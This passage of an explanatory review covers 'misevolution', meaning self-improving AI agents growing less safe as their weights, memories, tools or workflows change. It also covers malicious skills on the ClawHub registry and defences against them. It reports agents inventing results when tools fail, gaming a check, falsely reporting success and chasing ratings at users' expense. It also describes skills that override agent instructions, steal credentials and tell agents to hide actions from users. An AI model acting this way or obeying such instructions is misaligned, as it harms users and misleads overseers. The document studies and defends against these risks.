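where τᵢ is the trajectory of task i, rᵢ is the feedback on it, and u usually measures performance. Nothing in this sum goes down when the agent stops refusing harmful requests. The researchers then tested existing systems for each of the four parts.

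### Changes to the weights

Shao and colleagues first tested models trained with Absolute Zero, in which a model practices on coding puzzles it writes itself. The researchers gave the models the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, and also gave the two coding models 160 requests for malware from RedCode-Gen.

| Base model | Safe answers on HarmBench | Malware requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | – |
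| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

None of these models was especially safe to begin with. The losses on HarmBench were moderate, but the 7-billion-parameter coding model went from refusing 50 malware requests to refusing one. In a separate run of 200 training steps, tested every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

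The puzzles contained nothing harmful. To test whether reinforcement learning caused the decline in safety, the researchers took the puzzles that the smaller coding model had solved correctly and trained the original model to imitate the solutions. This lowered its HarmBench score further, to 52.3%, so the decline doesn't require reinforcement learning. Earlier researchers had also found that training on harmless data can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. One explanation is that safety training comes late in a model's development and changes it only superficially, so further training easily overwrites it.

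The second test used SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practicing on tasks of increasing difficulty. When a user asked it to insert a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, it refused before this practice but complied afterwards. On a benchmark of risky computer tasks, it completed the unsafe action in 55.3% of tasks after practice, up from 39.5% before.

Part of that rise comes from greater competence rather than less caution. On one phishing website, the original agent clicked a text box and then gave up. The trained agent was able to continue, and it clicked the button that led to the malicious page. Shao and colleagues describe this as a loss of risk awareness, but the original agent may never have detected the risk.

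### Changes to memory

SE-Agent, a different system with a similar name, repairs software and writes down strategies from its earlier attempts. With the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, three rounds of this raised its success on 50 software problems from 46% to 60%. The researchers then gave the model the malware requests, with the strategies in its prompt and its weights unchanged. Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

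An agent can also learn from its memory to pursue good ratings at the user's expense. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a memory of past actions and customer ratings. In one medical case, the memory showed low ratings when the agent had sent users to an emergency room and high ratings when it had reassured them. When a user then reported a gunshot wound to the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested rest and deep breathing and cited the ratings as its reason.

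In one run with a biased memory, a model judge rated 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 answers unsafe, compared with 14 of GPT-5's. Without the memory, no model gave an unsafe answer. But the prompt defined success as a rating of at least 90 out of 100, and the researchers had written the memories themselves, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would build a biased one.

In a smaller experiment, an agent using Qwen2.5-72B built up its memory over 100 simulated customer conversations and answered ten test questions after every ten conversations. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. In the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with good ratings. The error reproduction described earlier can make a stored lesson like this persist.

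The paper also reports that memory makes agents more likely to invent results when a tool fails. The researchers gave agents 30 tasks with broken tools, with or without a memory of about 1,300 plans for research questions. GPT-4.1 made up a result in 60% of the tasks without the memory and 70% with it. Qwen3-Coder-480B's rate rose from 63.3% to 73.3%. Each increase is a difference of three tasks, which could easily be chance.

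### Changes to tools

An agent that writes its own tools may save one with a security flaw and reuse it where the flaw matters. In one example, an agent wrote a function to check whether a web address belonged to a given site. The function checked only the end of the address, so it would accept `malicious_example.com` as part of `example.com`. The agent saved the function and later used it on a list that contained such an address.

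Shao and colleagues built 25 pairs of tasks like this, one for each type of vulnerability. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In about half of these cases the tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The paper doesn't test whether an agent that writes a new tool for the second task might make the same mistake, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the risk comes from reuse.

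Agents can also adopt tools that other people have written. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.3% of the samples. This test implicitly involves an attacker, since somebody has to plant the code.

### Changes to the workflow

AFlow searches for a better workflow by trying out changes and building on those that score well. It started from a single call to Qwen2.5-72B and, over 20 rounds of search, raised accuracy on a set of programming problems from 81.6% to 93.3%. The new workflow writes three solutions independently and has the model choose one. The agent then refused only 5.6% of malware requests, down from 36.3%, and carried out 83.1%, up from 54.4%, even though the workflow looks harmless.

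Choosing among three attempts could account for most of this drop in refusals. If each attempt independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the final step picks a solution whenever there is one, the final output is a refusal only 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to refuse the same requests each time, but a workflow can clearly reduce refusals without any change in the model.

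Choosing among candidate solutions can make the result more harmful. When asked for a program that sends spam under remote control, the model wrote two versions that only simulated contact with the controlling server and one that connected to it. The final step selected the working version because it best matched the description.

### How well the remedies worked

| What changed | Remedy | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy |
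|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7B) | training on 1,000 examples of safe answers | safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | telling the agent that its memories are only for reference | malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools from outside (Qwen3-235B) | telling the agent to check the code for risks | malicious projects refused | – | 7.3% | 69.0% |
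| Workflow (AFlow) | telling the final step to avoid unsafe solutions | malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Extra training recovered most of the safety lost through changes to the weights, but it needed outside data and would presumably have to be repeated after each new round of self-training. The reminder about memory didn't change SE-Agent's success at repairing software, but it recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals. For tools that an agent writes itself, Shao and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, scanning the code before saving it and having a model check it again before each reuse.

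### Eleven newer models

Several of the same researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory repeated the memory and tool tests on newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They again used 40 memory cases, 25 pairs of tool tasks and 371 malicious projects. In the table, the memory columns show the share of unsafe answers, averaged over the four lines of work. The last two columns show unsafe outcomes without and with a safety reminder.

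| Model | No memory | With memory | With memory and a reminder | Unsafe reuse of own tools | Malicious projects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 63% | 33% | 24% → 20% | 84% → 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% → 40% | 86% → 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13% | 78% | 38% | 56% → 16% | 95% → 3% |
| Grok 4 | 13% | 75% | 58% | 48% → 32% | 94% → 70% |
| Qwen3-Max | 13% | 73% | 70% | 44% → 36% | 94% → 65% |
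| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 10% | 68% | 58% | 44% → – | 94% → – |
| GLM-4.7 | 20% | 80% | 53% | 44% → 32% | 93% → 60% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 20% | 78% | 68% | 32% → 32% | 88% → 83% |
| Kimi K2 | 15% | 65% | 65% | 40% → 52% | 88% → 87% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 13% | 75% | 63% | 52% → 48% | 82% → 66% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 13% | 78% | 83% | 52% → 44% | 89% → 89% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that the biased memories didn't affect. But it reused tools unsafely about as often as the others and accepted most of the malicious projects until it got a reminder. The reminders worked well for a few models and hardly at all for Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS.

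The largest changes were in customer service, where ten of the eleven models gave unsafe answers in at least 90% of cases with the memory and 10% or less without it. In sales, the same ten models gave unsafe answers 40–80% of the time even without a memory, so learning can't explain all the unsafe answers there.

Liu and colleagues also report that the tool risks were zero before the agents began to learn. This is true by definition, because the test counts an outcome only if the agent reuses a saved tool or adopts an outside project. An agent that does neither scores zero, however insecure its code is.

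### Would ordinary use have the same effect?

These two studies give good evidence that misevolution can happen, but weak evidence about how often it happens in practice. They share authors and test cases, and the researchers supplied the memories. The newest models tested were available by January 2026, and developers have released new generations since. The runs were also short, with three rounds for SE-Agent and 100 conversations for the customer-service agent.

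*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about ordinary use. The agents built up memories from only harmless web and household tasks, and then received harmful requests. All seven models became less safe. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, the researchers also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful web requests that agents carried out.

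| Model | No memory | Memory of harmless tasks | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Longer prompts therefore explain little of the decline in safety. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the memories, which contain advice on how to get things done and almost none on when to stop. Retrieving more memories made GPT-4o less safe, even though each one was harmless. Safety did not recover in runs of up to 800 steps.

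Some of this again comes from the agent becoming more competent. The researchers read the cases in which memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18–39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so that it could complete a task it had previously failed. On the web tasks, this share was at most 17%.

An agent in regular use would also receive some harmful requests and could remember refusing them. When Zhao and colleagues added such refusals to GPT-4o's memory, the refusals largely prevented the loss of safety. But the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, because it refused too often.

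Learning doesn't always make an agent less safe. Liu and colleagues let agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents could rewrite their own file of basic instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to agents with four different models and tested each on 30 web pages containing hidden malicious instructions. Fewer attacks succeeded with all four models. With Qwen3-32B, the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 10.

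The likely reason is that Moltbook users discuss security a lot, with 34 of the 100 most popular posts about safety awareness. Most agents don't learn from material like that. An agent that books travel or fixes software mainly sees examples of completing tasks, so its experience is probably closer to that of Zhao and colleagues' agents.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some agents can rewrite the program that runs them, as well as adding to a memory or library. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats four steps:

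1. It picks an agent from an archive, favoring those that score well and have produced few successors so far.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes an improvement.
3. It makes the change in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive keeps weak agents too, because a change that lowers the score at first may lead to a better agent later. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays fixed.

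Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements weren't specific to one model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. The system improved less when the agent that wrote the changes stayed fixed, or when the system kept only the latest version instead of an archive.

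Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no sign of malicious behavior. But in a side experiment, the system gamed a check instead of fixing the problem it was meant to detect. The researchers warn that if a benchmark doesn't measure safety, each generation may drift further from what people want. One of the system's improvements was to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. AFlow lost most of its refusals with a similar workflow, and a coding benchmark wouldn't reveal such a loss.

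The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how it picks agents or maintains its archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit even the procedure by which they modify themselves. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

### What a safety test covers

Developers usually test a model before release. But an agent's behavior depends on its library L as well as its weights θ and the situation, so a test of θ with an empty library is weak evidence of how the agent will behave with the library it has built up a month later. SE-Agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% with its new memory. Its weights stayed the same, so a test of the model alone would have found 99.4% both before and after learning.

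A test of the whole agent soon becomes outdated too. The customer-service agent would have passed at round 50 and failed at round 60. An agent that saves a skill after every task changes slightly each time, and retesting it each time would often take more work than the task itself. Checking each new skill separately takes less work but can miss problems that arise from combinations, as with Zhao and colleagues' harmless memories.

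The number of test cases also limits what a test can show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in 40 memory cases. If those cases were a random sample of its work, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 7%, since a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing all 40 (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The simplest solution is to freeze the agent after testing, as ReSkill did with its robot programs. For agents that keep learning, Shao and colleagues recommend recording every change, running safety tests before a change takes effect, and keeping an earlier version to restore. EvoSkill and SELM already test changes to their libraries, but only for task performance. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that evidence of capability isn't evidence of safety unless the test also measures safety.

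*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested continuous checks on skill libraries. Half of the tasks the agents learned from were deliberately malicious, so this isn't misevolution in the sense used here (the next section covers attacks through skills). After learning, the agents received only harmless tasks, but their saved skills still led to harm in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method.

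Their remedy, SafeEvolve, has a model review each new skill and delete the unsafe parts. It also tracks the results of using each skill and retires skills linked to harm. In OpenClaw, SafeEvolve reduced harm on the later tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%. It sometimes removed steps that the agent needed for legitimate work, so the researchers also built a version that first tests the repaired skill on harmless tasks.

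### EU rules for systems that keep learning

Two EU laws explicitly cover systems that change after sale. The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. If a high-risk system keeps learning, Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires its developers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Under Article 43, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the law. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

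That exemption suits a system whose developer can specify how it will change. It is harder to apply to an agent that writes its own skills, because nobody knows at the first assessment what those skills will be.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for those built into products.

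The Machinery Regulation applies sooner, from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, lists this date as a correction from 14 January. The regulation covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", including robots. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behavior, as well as machines with such systems built in. One example would be a learned system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. This assessment rule seems not to cover a robot that learns to fold shirts if a separate, fixed system handles its safety functions.

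The regulation's Annex III applies more broadly to the control systems of self-evolving machines. These systems must keep a machine within its defined task and range of movement, and must allow people to correct the machine at any time.

The 2026 amendment also moves the detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to add them to Annex III. According to a memorandum from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), the new requirements must reflect the AI Act's main obligations, including risk management, reporting of serious incidents and monitoring of products after sale. For a machine that keeps learning, monitoring after sale matters most, because the first assessment covers only the version the manufacturer submitted.

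## Hermes Agent and ClawHub: skills in deployed assistants

Some agents already edit their own skills as they work for users. Hermes Agent is a personal assistant from Nous Research, a company that also trains language models. It runs on the user's own computer or a rented server, and users can give it work through apps such as Telegram and Slack. In *Hermes Agent*, Nous Research advertises the assistant as the only agent with a built-in learning loop, although Microsoft and the software company Warp now offer learning loops too.

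### When Hermes writes a skill

According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent has standing instructions to save a skill when it works out a multi-step procedure worth repeating, when it finds a way past errors or dead ends, and when the user corrects its approach. A background copy of the agent also reviews recent work about every ten turns and may write or revise skills.

Users can ask for a skill directly with the command `/learn`. They can point the agent at a folder or a web page, or describe a procedure. In one example from the documentation, similar to the travel claims in the first section, the user lists the steps for filing an expense (open the portal, choose a new expense, attach the receipt and submit), and Hermes turns them into a skill.

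Hermes stores its skills as SKILL.md packages in one folder on the machine where it runs. The skill names and descriptions loaded into the model's context at the start take up about 3,000 tokens.

Nous Research wants these skills to contain "lessons, not logs". Each pitfall should be written as a general rule with a brief reason, without the story behind it. In the ten-round experiment by Wang and colleagues, stored abstractions of this kind did worse than plain trajectories. The experiment didn't test Hermes, which can also search its past conversations, so the finding may not carry over.

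A new skill doesn't have to pass a test. An automatic checker flags problems with its form, such as excessive length, but never blocks it. Unless the user steps in, the agent itself decides whether a procedure worked, and Advani found that agents often report success when they have failed.

### How Hermes revises skills, and what the user can review

Hermes usually revises a skill by replacing a short passage. It can also rewrite the whole file, add supporting files or delete the skill.

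By default, it does all this without asking. Users can turn on an approval setting, which holds every change until they review the differences and accept or reject them. Either way, Hermes keeps a ledger of who changed what, and Nous Research's *Curator* explains how to use it to undo a single edit. If Hermes fails to write a ledger entry, the change still goes through.

The curator is a maintenance program that runs about once a week, when the agent has been idle for two hours. By default, it marks a skill as stale after 14 days without use and archives it after 30, although another passage in the documentation gives 30 and 90 days. It never deletes anything by itself. In an optional step, a model merges overlapping skills. The curator normally handles only skills that the background review created, not those that users wrote, requested or installed.

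Archiving keeps unneeded skills from filling the library, but the curator selects skills by how recently the agent used them, not by whether they helped. It therefore keeps a faulty skill that the agent uses every day and archives a correct one for annual tax returns after a month without use. Users can pin a skill to prevent it from being archived, but the agent can still edit it.

### Microsoft Foundry and Warp

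*Learning agent skills from production traces* (Komma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of Microsoft Foundry, a platform on which companies build and run agents. The feature writes skills from trajectories of an agent's work with real customers. In one trajectory, a customer wanted to cancel a $33 order placed four hours earlier, and the agent promised a full refund although its instructions specified a $5 fee after two hours. The logs showed no error, and other trajectories from the same week contained the same mistake.

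Foundry turns such mistakes into skills in several steps:

1. It takes a sample of recent trajectories and labels each one acceptable or in need of improvement.
2. A model compares trajectories with opposite labels and writes lessons. Each lesson has to quote the trajectory it came from, and the system drops any quote that it can't find there. A lesson left with no quotes goes too.
3. A planner looks at all the lessons and the agent's existing skills, and chooses the smallest change that would fix the problem.
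4. If the developer has set up an evaluation, the system compares the agent with and without the change on trajectories it didn't learn from.
5. After quality checks and a security scan, it saves the skill as a version that nobody can edit later. The developer decides whether to use it.

Warp sells software for running coding agents. Lloyd's *How to build a self-improvement loop for your Skills* gives the example of an agent that sorts incoming bug reports and feature requests. If the agent labels a request "ready to implement", a person might change the label to "needs info" and explain why. Once a day, a second agent reads these corrections and proposes an edit to the sorting skill.

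Kodithala's *The missing feedback loop for software factories* describes a later version of the loop in which AI judges supply some of the feedback. By default, they score a quarter of all runs on qualities such as efficiency and code quality. Every few hours, another agent looks for the causes of low scores and proposes changes, which the team reviews like any other code change. One judge flagged an agent that took and enlarged screenshots over 275 actions to check a one-line fix.

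| System | Who proposes a change | What tests it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | the agent or its background review | no required test | nobody, unless the user turns approval on |
| Microsoft Foundry | models that read recent trajectories | a comparison on other trajectories, if the developer has set one up | the developer |
| Warp | an agent that reads corrections and low scores | AI judges' scores on later runs, once the change is in use | the team |

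### What the companies have measured

Only Microsoft reports a measured gain. On its internal benchmarks, modeled on common office tasks, the learned skills raised agents' scores by 9.2 points on average and by up to 19.9 on questions the agents hadn't seen. Microsoft designed both the benchmarks and the product, and the figures don't show how much the skills help with real customers. The skill-writing feature is also new, and InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) lists the optimizer as still in preview in November 2026.

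Many developers have no evaluation of their own, so Foundry can write a scoring guide for them. Komma and colleagues report that this guide "pointed in the right direction" in 31 of 35 runs. If that means its scores correctly indicated whether a skill would help, a developer relying on them would have drawn the wrong conclusion in the other four runs.

Warp reports that it accepted more than ten proposed changes in a few days and that its agents' work became more efficient and less wordy. It did not compare these agents with ones that kept their old skills, so the improvement could have other causes, such as a newer model. Nous Research claims that Hermes becomes more capable the longer it runs, but gives no figures.

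Human approval is a useful safeguard, but skills still need to be tested. Microsoft's *SkillOpt* warns that skills tend to grow longer and drift with each rewrite, and that a sensible-looking revision can make an agent worse. Huang and colleagues' experiment supports this, since GPT-5.4 did no better than chance at picking the more useful of two skills by reading them. People may be better judges, but the experiment didn't test them.

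### OpenClaw and ClawHub

Agents can also install skills that strangers wrote. OpenClaw, the open-source assistant from the previous section, was earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. ClawHub is OpenClaw's public registry, where anyone can look for skills to install. Hermes can install skills from ClawHub too.

Users connect OpenClaw to some of their most sensitive accounts. *ClawdPwned*, a paper on malicious ClawHub skills, lists workplace chat, personal data, bank accounts and social media. According to Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, a skill has the same authority as the agent that runs it. A malicious skill can therefore use any account the agent has logged in to without breaking in.

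### 157 malicious skills among 98,380

The most careful count comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which list skills from public code repositories. They narrowed these down in three stages:

1. A program searched every skill for suspicious patterns, and GPT-5.2 looked for manipulative instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.
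2. The researchers ran each candidate for up to a minute in an isolated environment that contained fake passwords and keys. In 762 cases they saw suspicious behavior, such as an attempt to send the fake keys elsewhere.
3. Two researchers independently examined those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the rest were legitimate tools, such as password managers and programs for testing security.

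Most attackers wanted passwords and keys. Of the 157 skills, 110 worked mainly by downloading and running outside code, and many of these also collected credentials. Another 16 tried to take control of the agent by overriding its instructions, and eight did both. One email skill contained instructions to send a hidden copy of messages to an outside address and not to tell the user.

Of the skills, 85 came from one publisher. Each imitated a different brand, and all contained the same 26 lines of text, including a promise that the user's credentials would stay private.

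The true total is probably higher than 157. The researchers rechecked a tenth of the candidates they hadn't confirmed and found that about 2% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. At that rate, the study missed about 80 of these. Another 93% contained code that would run only under conditions that never arose during the one-minute test, so its effects are unknown. The researchers also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern.

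### Why most of the harm was in the text

Liu and colleagues counted 632 separate harmful elements in the 157 skills, 84% of them in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in program files.

Attackers can put so much in the text because the agent acts on what it reads. A person would probably become suspicious of an instruction never to ask the user's permission, but an agent may comply. Writing such an instruction also takes less skill than writing malware.

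The text doesn't have to manipulate the agent, either. The researchers classed only 209 of the 632 elements as attacks through instructions, such as hidden commands or attempts to override safety rules. Most of the harmful text must therefore have been of other kinds, such as a setup step that has the agent download and run a malicious program from elsewhere on the internet. In that case, the skill itself may contain no code at all.

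The 84% partly reflects one publisher's habits, because the brand imitations account for 370 of the 632 elements. But even if all 370 were in SKILL.md files, 162 of the other 262 (62%) were too.

### Why other counts are so much higher

Reports about ClawHub from the following weeks give much larger numbers. The security company Koi (2026) first found 341 malicious skills there and raised its count to 824 two weeks later.

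| Who counted | When | Where | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Koi | start of February 2026 | ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 | 12% |
| Koi | 16 February 2026 | ClawHub | 824 of over 10,700 | just under 8% |

These counts cover different registries, so they don't contradict each other. According to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, anyone with an account more than a week old on GitHub, a code-sharing site, could upload a skill to ClawHub.

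Most of the malicious skills in Koi's first count came from a single campaign. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of the 341 skills used fake setup requirements to install a program that steals data from Mac computers. The other 6 make up 0.2% of the 2,857 skills, which is close to the rate that Liu and colleagues found. A count of malicious skills therefore depends heavily on how many copies one attacker uploads.

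The methods differed too. Liu and colleagues counted a skill only after they saw it misbehave and two people confirmed it. Their test environment ran Linux and had no human user, so it might have missed skills that trick a person into installing Mac software. SC Media reported that Koi audited every skill then on ClawHub, with help from an OpenClaw agent.

Two other figures are harder to interpret. Unit 42 cites a report by the security company Bitdefender, which found that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analyzed were malicious. According to VPN Central, another company, Antiy, had linked 1,184 packages to 12 accounts by 5 February. That is more than Koi found eleven days later, possibly because Antiy included packages that ClawHub had already removed.

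### Leaked credentials and accidental flaws

A skill can be dangerous even if its author meant no harm. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) reports that the security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills and found that 283 (7.1%) exposed passwords or access keys to the language model. A key that the model has read can end up in a saved conversation or a reply, where other people may see it.

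Broader searches flag far more skills. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found potentially risky patterns in 26.1% of skills, and a scanner from the network company Cisco that rated 10.7% as critical. These figures are closer to upper limits than to counts of real flaws, because a backup tool and a data-stealing skill may both read private files and send them to a server.

### How well scanning works

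Scanning a skill's files without running them produces mostly false alarms. Liu and colleagues report that, even for the best such method, at most 1.1% of flagged skills were confirmed as malicious.

Running the skills works much better. On a test set of 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills, the researchers report 99.6% precision for their combined method. But they also report an average of 0.6 false alarms per round over five rounds, or three in total, which suggests a precision of about 98%.

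Even that precision wouldn't hold in a real registry, where almost all skills are harmless. The scanner wrongly flagged three of 150 harmless skills, or 2%. At the same rate, a scan of all 98,380 skills would flag nearly 2,000 harmless ones, more than ten for every malicious skill that the study confirmed. The same effect made verifiers less reliable on hard tasks in the first section. People have to check what the scanner flags, as the two researchers did.

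Different attacks also require different scanners. Monitoring what a program does can catch a skill that steals passwords, but it may miss one whose text persuades the agent to stop asking for permission. Catching that skill requires a scanner that can interpret the text. Scanners can also compare a skill's behavior with its description. This could have caught up to 73% of the 157 malicious skills, the share that did things their public descriptions gave no hint of.

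Recognizing a known campaign is easier. Two patterns, collecting credentials and running outside code, appeared together in 83 of the 85 brand imitations but only 5 of the other 72 malicious skills. A registry could also have blocked the imitations by searching for the 26 lines they share.

Hermes scans every skill that a user installs from a registry. Users can accept less serious warnings, but they can't override a "dangerous" rating. Nous Research doesn't report how many malicious skills the scanner catches. Koi's second count included fake security-scanning skills, so a supposed scanner can itself be a threat.

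### Provenance, permissions and isolation

Other defenses limit who can supply a skill or what the skill can do. The evidence for them is weaker than for scanning, because Liu and colleagues recommend several but don't test how many attacks they would stop.

Provenance is a record of where a skill came from and whether anyone has changed it. Hermes saves the source of each installed skill and a fingerprint of its contents, and treats skills from well-known companies more leniently than those from unknown publishers. The chip company NVIDIA signs its skills so that users can check who made them. Such checks would have exposed one of the 157 malicious skills, a copy of a legitimate one with three lines added to upload the user's files. But a signature confirms only who published a skill, not that the skill is safe.

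Permissions limit what a skill can access. With narrow enough permissions, a calculator skill couldn't read the user's passwords. But the skills that Liu and colleagues studied typically run with all of the user's privileges, so a harmless-sounding calculator in their collection could give an attacker control of the computer.

Isolation means running the agent in a separate environment that contains few of the user's files. Hermes can run this way, which reduces the damage from stolen files and keys. But isolation would do little against the email skill, because an email assistant must be able to send email. To stop that attack, the user would have to approve each recipient, or a program would have to block unfamiliar ones.

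Removing malicious skills from a registry protects only people who haven't installed them yet. The registries removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them, but attackers had been able to publish such skills for about three months. Checking every new skill by hand would also be difficult. Later in 2026, the researchers counted 12.6 times as many skills as in January, which would be about 1.2 million.

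### Skills an agent writes and skills it installs

A skill that an agent writes for itself is more likely to contain a mistake than an attack. It also usually stays with one user, whereas a malicious skill in a public registry can reach thousands. Self-written and installed skills therefore need different checks. Users need to know who wrote an installed skill and whether it does anything it shouldn't. When the agent wrote the skill itself, the important question is whether it works better and just as safely with the skill, which a malware scan can't determine. As the previous section explained, even memories of harmless tasks can make an agent more willing to carry out harmful requests.

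Hermes scans installed skills before use, but it can save skills it writes itself without testing or approval. A separate setting lets users scan those for dangerous patterns too.

The two kinds can also mix. Hermes can write a skill from a web page, and if an attacker controls that page, harmful instructions could enter the library as the agent's own work. Foundry faces a similar risk because it learns from conversations with customers, some of whom may be dishonest. However, its developers see each skill before using it.

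Mixing can also happen in the other direction, when the background review in Hermes learns something new about a task and rewrites an installed skill. To preserve the edit, Hermes stops replacing the skill with newer versions once it no longer matches the fingerprint saved at installation. If the original author fixes a security flaw, the user won't receive the fix unless they force the update, which discards what the agent had learned.
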